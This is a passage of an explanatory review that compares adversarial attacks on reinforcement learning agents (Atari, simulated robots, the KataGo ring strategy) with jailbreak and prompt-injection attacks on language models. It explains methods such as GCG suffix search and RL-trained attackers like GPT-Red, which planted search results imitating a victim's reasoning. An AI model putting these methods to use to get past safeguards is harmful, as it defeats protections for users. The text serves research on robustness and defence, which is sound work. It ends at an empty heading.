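The Atari agents in the study saw four frames of 84 by 84 pixels at a time, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. If every weight has the same size $m$ and $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the attack raises the sum by about $28m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only $0.17m$. The attack shifts the sum 168 times as far because all its changes push the sum in the same direction, and this advantage grows with the number of inputs.

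A neural network isn't a weighted sum, but over short distances it often behaves like one. The attacker therefore replaces the weights with the gradient, which measures how steeply the network's error rises as each pixel changes:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ for its output and $J$ for the error. A frame of a video game has no correct action in the way that a photograph has a correct label, so the researchers assumed that the agent plays well and treated its most probable action as correct. $J$ is then minus the logarithm of that action's probability, so raising $J$ makes the agent less likely to take it.

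With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, agents in many cases lost half their score or more. A change that size is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the altered frame as an image file would erase the change. It is too small to see, but an attacker would have to make it by altering the numbers inside the agent's software, because putting something in front of a camera could not produce it.

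The researchers also tried changing a few pixels by a lot, which did the most harm for the same total change. In Pong, the best attack of this kind drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Like the rigged floor sensor in the corridor, the altered picture gives false information that would mislead a person too, whereas the faint version contains none that a person could recognize.

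*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) also found that very small changes easily fooled an agent playing Pong. Later attackers took several small gradient steps instead of one. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) took ten steps and changed each pixel by at most one brightness level. An ordinary agent's score fell from 21, a perfect score, to −21, the worst possible, in Pong, and from 34 to 0 in Freeway, a game about crossing a road.

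### Training an agent to attack another agent

The gradient-sign attack treats each frame separately and makes the agent's preferred action less likely whether or not the choice matters. A better attacker would plan ahead and might tamper only at critical moments. Zhang and colleagues (2020) defined the state-adversarial MDP to study the best possible attacker. It adds to the ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show when the true state is $s$, such as all readings within a certain sensor error. The attacker picks an observation $\hat{s}$ from this set and the agent acts on it, but the environment transitions from the true state. Without a limit on $B(s)$, the attacker could show anything, and the problem could become trivial.

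If the agent's policy is fixed, its value under the strongest attacker satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid \hat s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s')+\gamma \tilde V(s')\bigr)$$

This is the Bellman equation for the corridor robot with two changes. The policy acts on $\hat s$ instead of $s$, and the attacker chooses $\hat s$ to minimize the total.

From the attacker's side, the agent is part of the environment. The attacker sees the true state, chooses what observation to show the agent, and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. This is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), so the attacker can use reinforcement learning to look for the best attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used this method against four simulated robots that had learned to move forward.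 For each robot, every attack had the same limit on how much it could change the sensor readings.

| Robot | Reward without attack | Random noise | Strongest earlier attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 2101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 3007 | 1336 | 1086 |
| Ant | 5687 | 5261 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 5486 | 489 | −660 |

Random noise reduced the four-legged Ant's reward by about 7%. The earlier attack stopped it from moving, and the learned attack made it walk the wrong way. The attacker only needed to run the victim many times, without looking inside its network as the gradient-sign attack does. The argument doesn't depend on robots or images, but it does require the victim's policy to stay fixed while the attacker trains. A policy usually stays fixed once a developer has released the system.

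### When the policy is at fault

A better neural network would not prevent all of these failures. Zhang and colleagues also attacked an agent with no network, which looked up the best action for each square of a small grid in a table. Without interference, it always reached its goal. When the attacker could report a neighbouring square instead of the true one, the agent repeatedly walked into a trap. Since the table was already optimal, the agent failed because it treated every reported square as its true position.

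A smaller example shows why acting at random can help. A robot moves between two cells, each with a red and a blue button. The correct button is red in cell 1 and blue in cell 2. Pressing the correct button earns a reward of 1 and sends the robot to the other cell, while pressing the wrong one earns nothing and leaves the robot in place. A sensor reports which cell the robot is in, and the attacker can make it report either one. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

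When the sensor is accurate, the robot presses the right button every time and collects $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. If the attacker swaps the readings, the same robot always presses the wrong button and collects 0. There are only three other rules that don't involve chance. Always pressing red earns at most one reward before the robot gets stuck in cell 2, and always pressing blue gets it stuck in cell 1. Reversing the response to each reading fails if the attacker leaves the sensor alone.

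Now let the robot flip a coin at each step. The sensor no longer affects its choice, so the attacker has no power over it. Half the time it earns 1 and moves, and half the time it stays, which gives the same value $V$ from either cell:

$$V=\tfrac12\,(1+0.9V)+\tfrac12\,(0.9V)\quad\Rightarrow\quad V=5$$

The coin is worth half as much as trusting an honest sensor, but far more than any predictable rule under attack.

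Even the coin isn't the best rule from every starting point. Pressing red 53% of the time is worth 5.01 from cell 1 but only 4.95 from cell 2, and pressing blue 53% of the time swaps those values. No rule based on the current reading alone is best in both cells. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020, with a three-state example, that under attack a random policy sometimes beats every deterministic one, and that sometimes no stationary policy (one that applies the same rule to the current observation at every step) is best in every state.

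An agent with memory can overcome this problem. If the robot notices whether a press worked, it only has to guess once. After that it knows which cell it is in and can ignore the sensor, so it can expect to collect 9.5. In the grid, an agent that used its past observations and actions almost completely defeated the attacker that had trapped the agent without memory. Giving the simulated robots memory did little by itself, but Zhang and colleagues found that it helped when the robots also trained against a learned attacker.

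These examples may make the problem look more fundamental than it usually is. In the two cells, the attacker makes the agent confuse situations that require different actions. Changing a pixel's brightness in Pong leaves the ball where it was, so the best move stays the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that a best policy does exist if the attacker can only show observations that call for the same best action as the true state. That policy is deterministic and is also the best one without an attacker. They argue that states where this condition fails are too rare in complex tasks to matter much.

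On their account, agents fail because of how they learn. Standard training reduces the average error across the states an agent visits, which can leave large errors in a few places for an attacker to find. Robustness requires reducing the largest error instead. A jailbreak seems closer to this case than to the two cells, since the model should refuse a harmful request however it is worded.

### Opponents that win by lying down

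The attacks described so far edit the victim's observations, which an outsider usually cannot do. Gleave and colleagues let the attacker control only an opponent's body. In one of their games, a humanoid robot has to run past a blocker and cross a finish line. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps against copies of past opponents. The attackers trained for 20 million, less than 3% as long, against a victim whose policy stayed fixed. The fixed victim is therefore part of the attacker's environment, as in the learned observation attack.

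An ordinary trained blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The attacker stopped the runner in 86% of games without standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To test whether seeing the opponent caused the falls, the researchers masked the runner's view by replacing the opponent's position in its observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner beat the attacker in 99% of games, so seeing the attacker had made it lose. Masking made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of the time instead of 47%, because seeing the opponent normally helps.

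In this game, opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time, even though a random opponent produced almost as unusual a pattern of activity in the victims' networks as the attacker did. Unfamiliar input alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, and the attacker had to search for the particular unfamiliar input that did damage. The evidence is less clear in a penalty shootout, where random and motionless opponents won 30% to 50% of games.

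The attack also had limits. In a sumo match, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents. It did worse still when both wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker then controls only 15 of the numbers the victim observes, instead of 24. This is consistent with the gradient-sign attack, where each extra input adds to the damage, but the two bodies also differ in other ways.

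Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new attacker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the original had, this time by tripping it. The retraining seems to have fixed the runner's confusion but left it vulnerable to being tripped.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The runner was not an especially capable agent, and a stronger one might not have such flaws. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the experiment that Gleave's essay relies on, by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could not give KataGo false observations, because both players in Go see the whole board and can only place stones or pass.

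KataGo learned by playing against itself, while the attacker learned by playing against KataGo. The attacker trained only on its own moves because it was meant to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. It first practised against early, weak versions of KataGo, because a beginner would lose every game to the full-strength program and learn little.

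The first successful attack got the Go program KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, which ended the game. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training budget and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked this attack with a hand-written rule and trained again. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often dropped only one move before the capture.

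The attacker's win rate fell slowly as KataGo examined more positions per move. The 97% win rate that Gleave cites was against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. The attacker won 82% of games at a million positions and 72% at ten million, although both figures come from only 50 games. Examining ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end home computers. KataGo's developers later trained it on ring positions, which stopped the original attacker but not a retrained one.

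The attacker was not good at Go and lost to amateurs, yet it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. This was surprising because an idealized form of self-play provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and some researchers had argued that among very strong players, the better one should reliably win.

The attack on KataGo is stronger evidence for a general weakness than the Atari results. KataGo received an accurate and complete view of the board but still misjudged positions that a person would understand. A language model similarly receives the user's actual words. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

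### Whether an attack on one agent works on another

An attacker who cannot study the target agent may be able to develop an attack on a similar one. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the researchers computed image changes against one agent and used them on another that had learned the same game. These attacks did less damage than attacks computed against the target itself, especially when the two agents had learned by different algorithms, but they still lowered scores significantly in most games. Attacks that changed a few pixels by a lot were almost as effective on the second agent as on the first.

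In Go, the results depended on who was attacking. Without further training, the program that beat KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It was still predicting the replies KataGo would make, so it often got the other programs' moves wrong. A Go expert on the research team then studied the program's games and learned the ring strategy. Playing without computer help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the strategy to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

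So the programs share a flaw, even though an attack tuned to one barely works on the others. A person who understood the attack could adapt it to each opponent. If an automated attack transfers poorly between two systems, that is therefore weak evidence that they fail for different reasons. Wang and colleagues also warn that someone could develop an attack on a public system and use it on a private one.

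*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) tests whether attacks transfer between different tasks. Korkmaz computed a change to a single frame of one Atari game that would alter the agent's choice of action, then added the same change to every frame of another game played by a different agent. The paper measures damage as lost score, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the agent scores as badly as one that always picks the worst action.

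Changes computed with one method caused damage of 0.31 to 0.99 in six games, while random noise of the same size caused at most 0.08. Some of the transferred changes also harmed agents trained to resist attacks. One computed in CrazyClimber cut the performance of such agents by 54.6% in RoadRunner and 65.9% in Pong.

Applying the same change to every frame can do more harm than tailoring changes to each frame. In the game JamesBond, the fixed change caused damage of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for the tailored ones. The fixed change kept pushing the agent toward the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, while the tailored changes pushed it toward a different action in every frame.

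Korkmaz concludes that the games contain patterns that are useful for playing but easy to disturb, and that agents in different games learn to rely on similar patterns. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the finding as evidence that agents learn an approximately linear structure, which would also explain why the simple gradient-sign attack works so well.

But the evidence for transfer between tasks is mixed. With another standard way of computing the change, the damage in three of the six games fell below 0.04, about the same as random noise. Korkmaz's results make a shared weakness among game-playing agents plausible, but all the games come from the same console, so the results don't show that the weakness extends to agents with other kinds of input, let alone to text.

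### How robust trained agents are now

Many defences try to make an agent's actions change little when its observation changes little. Zhang and colleagues justified this in 2020 with a bound on how much value an attacker can take away:

$$\max_{s}\bigl(V(s)-\tilde V(s)\bigr)\le \alpha\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\bigr),\qquad \alpha=2\Bigl(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Bigr)\max|R|$$

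The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, although no state can be worth more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker cannot shift the probability of any set of actions by more than about half a percentage point. It gives developers a reason to train agents whose action probabilities change little under attack, but they can rarely use it to work out how much reward an agent is guaranteed to keep.

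This training works completely in simple cases. Zhang and colleagues trained a Pong agent that kept its perfect score of 21, and they proved that changing each pixel by up to one brightness level could not alter any of its actions. In RoadRunner they could prove this for only 47.5% of actions, though the attacks they tried didn't lower the score. Korkmaz's transferred attacks succeeded against agents trained by the same method. The results are compatible because the proof covers only changes limited at each pixel, while Korkmaz limited the total size of the change.

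Robust training often makes agents worse at their ordinary task. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measured this on the four simulated robots. It compared ordinary training, training against the strongest attacker, and its own method, which uses a weaker attacker. Each pair of numbers below gives the reward without an attack, then the reward under the worst of six attacks.

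| Robot | Ordinary training | Strongest attacker in training | Weaker attacker in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 5024 / 2825 |

Training against the strongest attacker left the Ant almost unaffected by attacks but reduced its ordinary reward by 68%. Across the four robots, the loss ranged from 32% to 72%. This seems to contradict a theorem, from an overlapping team, that the best robust policy is also the best ordinary one. Li and colleagues explain that the theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. Training improves a policy in small steps and stops when no small step helps. The strongest attacker creates many such stopping points, so the agent ends up with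 a mediocre policy that is hard to attack. Even in a toy problem with two states, training got stuck this way from about a third of the starting policies.

Their weaker attacker tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible instead of directly minimizing its reward. They combine this with some ordinary training. The resulting agents perform about as well as ordinary ones when nobody attacks them, which suggests that much of the conflict comes from the training method. But they still lose between 34% and 64% of their reward under the worst attack. There may also be a drawback that these scores don't measure, since *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that training for certified robustness limits how well agents generalize.

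Attacks have improved along with defences. The learned attack of 2021 reduced an ordinary Ant agent's score to −872. The strongest attack in the 2025 comparison reduced a similar agent's score to −3107. It trains an attacker to choose a harmful direction, then uses the gradient to find the sensor change that pushes the agent that way. The losses measured for the improved agents are minimum estimates, because another attacker might do more damage than any of the six tested.

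## Whether prompt attacks exploit the same weakness by the same methods

Most attacks on reinforcement learning agents either use the gradient of the agent's network or train an opponent by reinforcement learning. Researchers have since tried both methods on language models. Gradient methods needed a lot of adaptation and still work less reliably on text than on images, while trained attackers needed little adaptation and have become very effective. It is harder to establish whether language models fail for the same reason as agents, because a general search method can find unrelated flaws in different systems.

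### Why a gradient step fails on text

The gradient-sign attack changes every pixel by a tiny amount, and thousands of these changes add up. Text doesn't allow such small changes because each token comes from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker has to replace whole tokens. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the input, which makes it a poor guide to the effect of replacing a token.

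Text also has no equivalent of the small pixel changes that are sure to preserve the meaning of a Pong frame. Adding "not" to a prompt can reverse an instruction, while rewriting the whole prompt can leave its meaning unchanged.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, compared text attacks with image attacks as ways to make a chatbot produce toxic text. When the attacker could change 30 tokens, the better of two existing search methods succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid such output.

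Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attacks on Vicuna had failed because the model was robust or because the search methods were weak. They built a set of test cases for GPT-2, an older model, and used brute force to make sure that every case had a solution. The better method solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failures against Vicuna were therefore little evidence that Vicuna was robust.

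Attacks through images had the opposite result. A chatbot that accepts images converts each one into vectors, which the language model processes together with the vectors for its text tokens. Pixels can vary almost continuously, so an attacker can follow the gradient from the model's output back to the image. Carlini and colleagues started from random noise, did not tightly limit the changes to it, and made all four models they attacked produce the toxic text every time.

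Two of the systems, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, were built around Vicuna, so nearly the same network that had resisted the text attacks failed completely when the attacker could use an image. The text attacks seem to have failed because their search methods missed prompts that would have worked. The image results don't prove this, because an image can produce vectors that no text produces, and Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that a better search would find harmful text prompts.

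### Gradient-guided suffix search

A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found such prompts with a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), described in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG appends a 20-token suffix to the harmful request and improves the suffix step by step. Because the request itself doesn't change, the attacker doesn't need a distance limit to preserve its meaning.

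The search looks for a suffix that makes the model open its reply by agreeing, since a model that has started to agree usually continues (the "competing objectives" that Wei and colleagues describe). If $x$ is the prompt including the suffix and $y^{*}$ is an agreeable opening, the attacker minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log p(y^{*}\mid x)$$

A token enters the network as a long list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. An attacker who has the network's parameters can calculate the slope of the loss for every entry in the list, even though only whole tokens are allowed. Write $g_{i,v}$ for the slope at position $i$ and token $v$. Replacing token $v$ with token $v'$ then changes the loss by roughly

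$$g_{i,v'}-g_{i,v}$$

This is the same straight-line approximation that the gradient-sign attack relies on. It is accurate enough to choose pixel changes directly, but for tokens it is only accurate enough to shortlist replacements. GCG shortlists the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It then runs the model on 512 of these, chosen at random, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It repeats the whole procedure 500 times.

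Zou and colleagues used 25 harmful requests to find a single suffix for each model and tested it on 100 new requests. The suffix worked on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Meta's Llama 2 chatbot. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that considers only one position at a time, did equally well on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama 2. Two other gradient methods never exceeded 6%.

Gradient attacks do carry over to language models, but without the small compute requirement that made them so useful against agents. The gradient-sign attack needs one gradient calculation per video frame, while GCG needs 500, plus 256,000 trial runs of the model, to find one short suffix. In late 2025 Nasr and colleagues still called gradient attacks on text "unreliable", because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects on a model's behaviour. They generally recommended methods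 that work on the text directly. Against one defence they tested, however, their gradient attack succeeded almost as often as their reinforcement learning attack, 96% of the time compared with 98%.

### Training an attacker

Researchers can train an attacker against a language model the way Gleave and colleagues trained their blocker. The attacker's action is a prompt, and its reward measures how fully the victim complied. This training doesn't require calculating a gradient through the victim's tokens.

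Many of these attackers are themselves language models that learn through an algorithm called group relative policy optimization. The attacker writes a group of candidate prompts for the same goal, and the algorithm compares each candidate's reward $r$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes candidates with a positive $A$ more likely. If every candidate fails, all the rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing. Wang and colleagues avoided the same problem in Go by first training their attacker against weak versions of KataGo. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), an attacker that keeps reinforcing successful prompts can also end up with a narrow, repetitive set of them, so recent methods push it toward varied wording.

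OpenAI has taken this approach furthest. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that specializes in prompt injection. Its training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker may change one thing the victim reads, such as a search result, and can try out drafts on the victim before submitting one. In a preliminary test with an attacker that had no special training, revising drafts in sequence worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

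Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human contestants when it had to write a single attack, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans did. GPT-Red also found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and against an AI-run vending machine. Nine months earlier, people still outperformed automated attacks. On a selection of cases from the study by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

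Gleave and colleagues trained their adversarial policies against a fixed victim. Wallace and colleagues instead trained GPT-Red against a varied group of models that were learning to resist it, to keep it from fitting the quirks of a single victim.

### Which parts of the training matter

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train attackers against language models since 2022, but mostly as a ready-made tool. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) examines the components of one such attacker to find out what makes it work. A small network chooses among five ways to edit a prompt template, such as shortening or rephrasing it, and a helper language model makes the edit. The researchers then insert harmful questions into the template and send them to the victim model. The reward depends on how closely the victim's answers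 resemble those of a chatbot without safety training.

They compared a dense reward, which gives partial credit for any resemblance, with a sparse reward, which gives credit only when the resemblance passes a threshold. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that each victim answered.

| Victim | No attack | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 13.8 | 32.4 | 36.8 |
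| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 25.0 | 31.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 16.3 | 63.1 | 46.4 |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8 | 59.2 | 49.4 |

Mohammedalamen and colleagues conclude that dense rewards and long episodes are the main reasons such attacks succeed, but their results are more mixed. The dense reward did slightly better on the two Llama models, with overlapping confidence intervals, and clearly worse on Qwen3 and Tiny Aya. Longer episodes, of up to 50 edits, helped attacks on the Llama models, but five edits worked best on Qwen3, and the number of edits made almost no difference on Tiny Aya.

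Their explanation is that partial credit helps when success is rare but hurts when it is common. The experiments with added safeguards support this. When separate models screened the prompts and answers, which made success rarer, the dense reward, which gives partial credit, did better in every combination. But Qwen3 answered fewer harmful questions than the larger Llama model before the attack, so it wasn't obviously the easier target.

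The attacker did worse with ten kinds of edit than with five on the same training budget, probably because it had more to explore. Training on 20 harmful questions worked better than training on 5 or 520. Replacing the usual learning algorithm with a quite different type made little difference.

An attacker on a language model is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, and it struggles with rare rewards and large sets of actions as game-playing agents do. The exact success rates deserve less weight, because the victim models were all small and the scoring may have inflated the rates. An answer counted as harmful if it resembled the reference answer and contained no typical words of refusal, but some of the reference answers may themselves have been refusals.

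### One attack on footballers and GPT-2

Ideally, researchers would test whether agents and language models fail for the same reason by attacking both in the same way and examining what goes wrong inside them. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) came closest in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, where they trained attackers that could observe the victim's internal state, first in a simulated football game and then against GPT-2.

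In the football game, each player controlled a team of eleven. Ordinary attackers saw only the pitch. Other attackers also saw the victim's action probabilities, its estimate of how well it was doing, or its network's activations. Across 20 victims, the attackers that saw the activations did as well after 5 million time steps as ordinary attackers after 50 million, and they went on to do better.

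The attack on GPT-2 worked differently. GPT-2 wrote ten tokens, the attacker altered the activations for those tokens in one of the network's layers, and GPT-2 then wrote fifteen more. The attacker's reward was the toxicity of the result. Attackers that could see GPT-2's activations learned faster than those that saw only the text, but after 150,000 steps both performed about equally well.

In both cases, information about the victim's internals helped the attacker, at least early on. This shows that one method works on two kinds of system, but it is much weaker evidence that the systems share a flaw. Casper and colleagues measured how fast the attackers learned, not why the victims failed, and such information would probably help an attacker whatever the weakness was.

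The two attacks also influenced their victims in different ways. The football attacker could only move its own players, while the GPT-2 attacker changed the victim's internal state directly, which no user can do by typing a prompt. Each attack on GPT-2 lasted a single step, so the experiment could not reveal a weakness that depends on a sequence of steps. GPT-2 also had no safety training for an attacker to overcome.

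Other evidence counts against a cause specific to reinforcement learning. Vicuna learned by imitating conversations with ChatGPT, without any reinforcement learning, yet GCG broke it more easily than it broke Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF. Carlini and colleagues used altered images to attack two versions of MiniGPT-4, only one of which used a language model trained with RLHF. The attacks succeeded every time on both versions and required about the same amount of change to the image.

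### What the attackers find

The runner in Gleave and colleagues' experiment fell over when it saw a contorted body that conveyed nothing. GCG suffixes are similarly meaningless to most readers. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend instead to produce text a person can understand. Nasr and colleagues found that theirs often succeeded by imitating the system's own instructions. In one of GPT-Red's attacks, a planted search result imitated the victim's private reasoning, and the victim referred to the planted text as if it were its own earlier thinking.

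These prompts deceive the model about who wrote the text, which a sensor reading or a stone on a Go board can't do. The method that works on agents therefore exposes a weakness in language models that agents don't seem to have, as the instruction-following account predicts.

The type of attacker also influences which attacks are found. Most of these attackers are language models trained on human writing, so they are likely to try readable text first. GCG has no such bias and finds strings that look like noise. Language models are evidently vulnerable to both, so a researcher who uses only one kind of attacker may get a one-sided view of what causes the vulnerability.

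### Attacks that transfer between models

Zou and colleagues optimized several suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial chatbots whose parameters they could not see. At least one suffix worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 66% to Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. Without a suffix, none of these models answered more than 8% of the requests.

These rates are not comparable with the KataGo attacker's much lower win rate against other Go programs. The Go attacker trained against KataGo alone, whereas Zou and colleagues optimized each suffix against two or more models at once. They also suspect that the suffixes worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers.

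There are similarities, however. In both fields, an attack transfers less well when it fits one victim too closely. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, success on other models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, although the suffix was still improving slightly on the models used to build it. People can also succeed in both fields where the automated attack fails, as they did with the ring strategy in Go. One of Zou's co-authors spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all the reworded requests worked.

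Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a general explanation of when attacks transfer, based on whether they target a network's input or its internal representations. Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into internal features $\phi(x)$ and produces the output $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network could compute the same outputs with its internal features rotated by a matrix $Q$. Any change to the input then affects both outputs equally. But a change $\delta$ to the internal features shifts the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$.

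If the rotation is random and there are $H$ features, the best internal attack on one network has, on average, only a fraction of its effect on the other:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

Here $R$ is the effect on the other network divided by the effect on the original one. GPT-2's smallest version has 768 features per layer, which gives an $R$ of about 3%. The effect is as likely to help the other network as to harm it.

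Their experiments broadly agree. When they optimized 80 artificial vectors to jailbreak one language model and fed them to other models of the same width, the vectors mostly had no effect. Text suffixes optimized on two vision-language models succeeded from 0% to 100% of the time on 14 others, and seemed to do better when the source and target models shared a language model. Images are inputs, but a vision-language model turns them into vectors that act more like a change to its internals. This would explain why two earlier teams could not get image jailbreaks to transfer, even though they are effective against the model they target.

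By this account, the GPT-2 attack by Casper and colleagues would be unlikely to transfer, because it acts on internal activations. Attacks on Atari agents change the input and partly transfer, as the account would predict. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a related explanation from image research, that different models learn similar fragile features. Korkmaz explains the transfer between Atari games in much the same way.

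The transfer of attacks between chatbots and between games is modest evidence of a shared cause. Transfer between two chatbots shows that they have a flaw in common, and transfer between two games shows the same for the agents that play them. Neither kind of transfer is from agents to chatbots, and an attack made of Go moves can't be tried directly on a chatbot.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

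If prompt attacks exploited simple gaps in a model's ability, larger models should resist them better. FAR.AI tested this in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) by turning language models of various sizes into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, then attacking them by appending ten tokens. Larger models were somewhat more robust, but the trend was weak and noisy. Chance differences in training could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

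Size mattered much more once the models trained on examples of attacks. Larger models then improved faster and ended up more robust. When the researchers tripled the number of search steps, attacks on the larger film-review classifiers succeeded less than 20% of the time after ten rounds of training, compared with about 50% for the smaller ones.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much compute this training needs to bring the success rate of suffix search down to 10%. The amount grew roughly as $N^{0.6}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. This holds only if the training uses a strong attack. No model trained against random tokens reached the 10% target, whatever its size.

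Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can also help. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that more reasoning made models more robust to attacks they had not been trained against. Larger pretraining runs had brought little improvement. KataGo also lost less often to its attacker when it examined more positions per move. In both cases, the extra computation reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

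Later studies found limits to this benefit. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) confirmed that small open models resist prompt injection better when they reason longer, but found that the effect reverses if the attacker can see the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studied attacks through images and found that the benefit depends on how closely the attacked input resembles the training data. For models with little or no training against attacks, extra computation helped only when the researchers limited the attacker to smaller changes.

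A model's size also affects some attacks more than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared versions of the Qwen 2.5 model with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The largest was well protected against GCG but almost as vulnerable as the smallest to jailbreaks that take little computation and need no long search. Part of the protection comes from the computation GCG requires, since each of its many trial runs takes about 14 times as much on a model 14 times as large. Still, the comparison fits the idea that language models have more than one weakness.

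Prompt attacks that use meaningless suffixes resemble attacks on reinforcement learning agents. In both cases, a search that ignores meaning finds a rare input that the network handles badly, and training against the search helps. This supports a common cause for some prompt attacks, but reinforcement learning is not that cause, because image classifiers and chatbots trained only by imitation have the same problem. Readable jailbreaks and injections depend on what the text says and who appears to be saying it. For those, the evidence supports the claim that the same methods work, but not that the cause is the same.

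## Whether attacks spread over many steps work on conversations

A meaningless suffix on a prompt or an altered video frame can fool a neural network in a single step. Agents act over many steps, though, and some attacks on them depend on choosing the right moment or on gradually steering the agent into a bad state. If such attacks also work on conversations, language models and agents have more in common than their use of neural networks.

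### Choosing the moment

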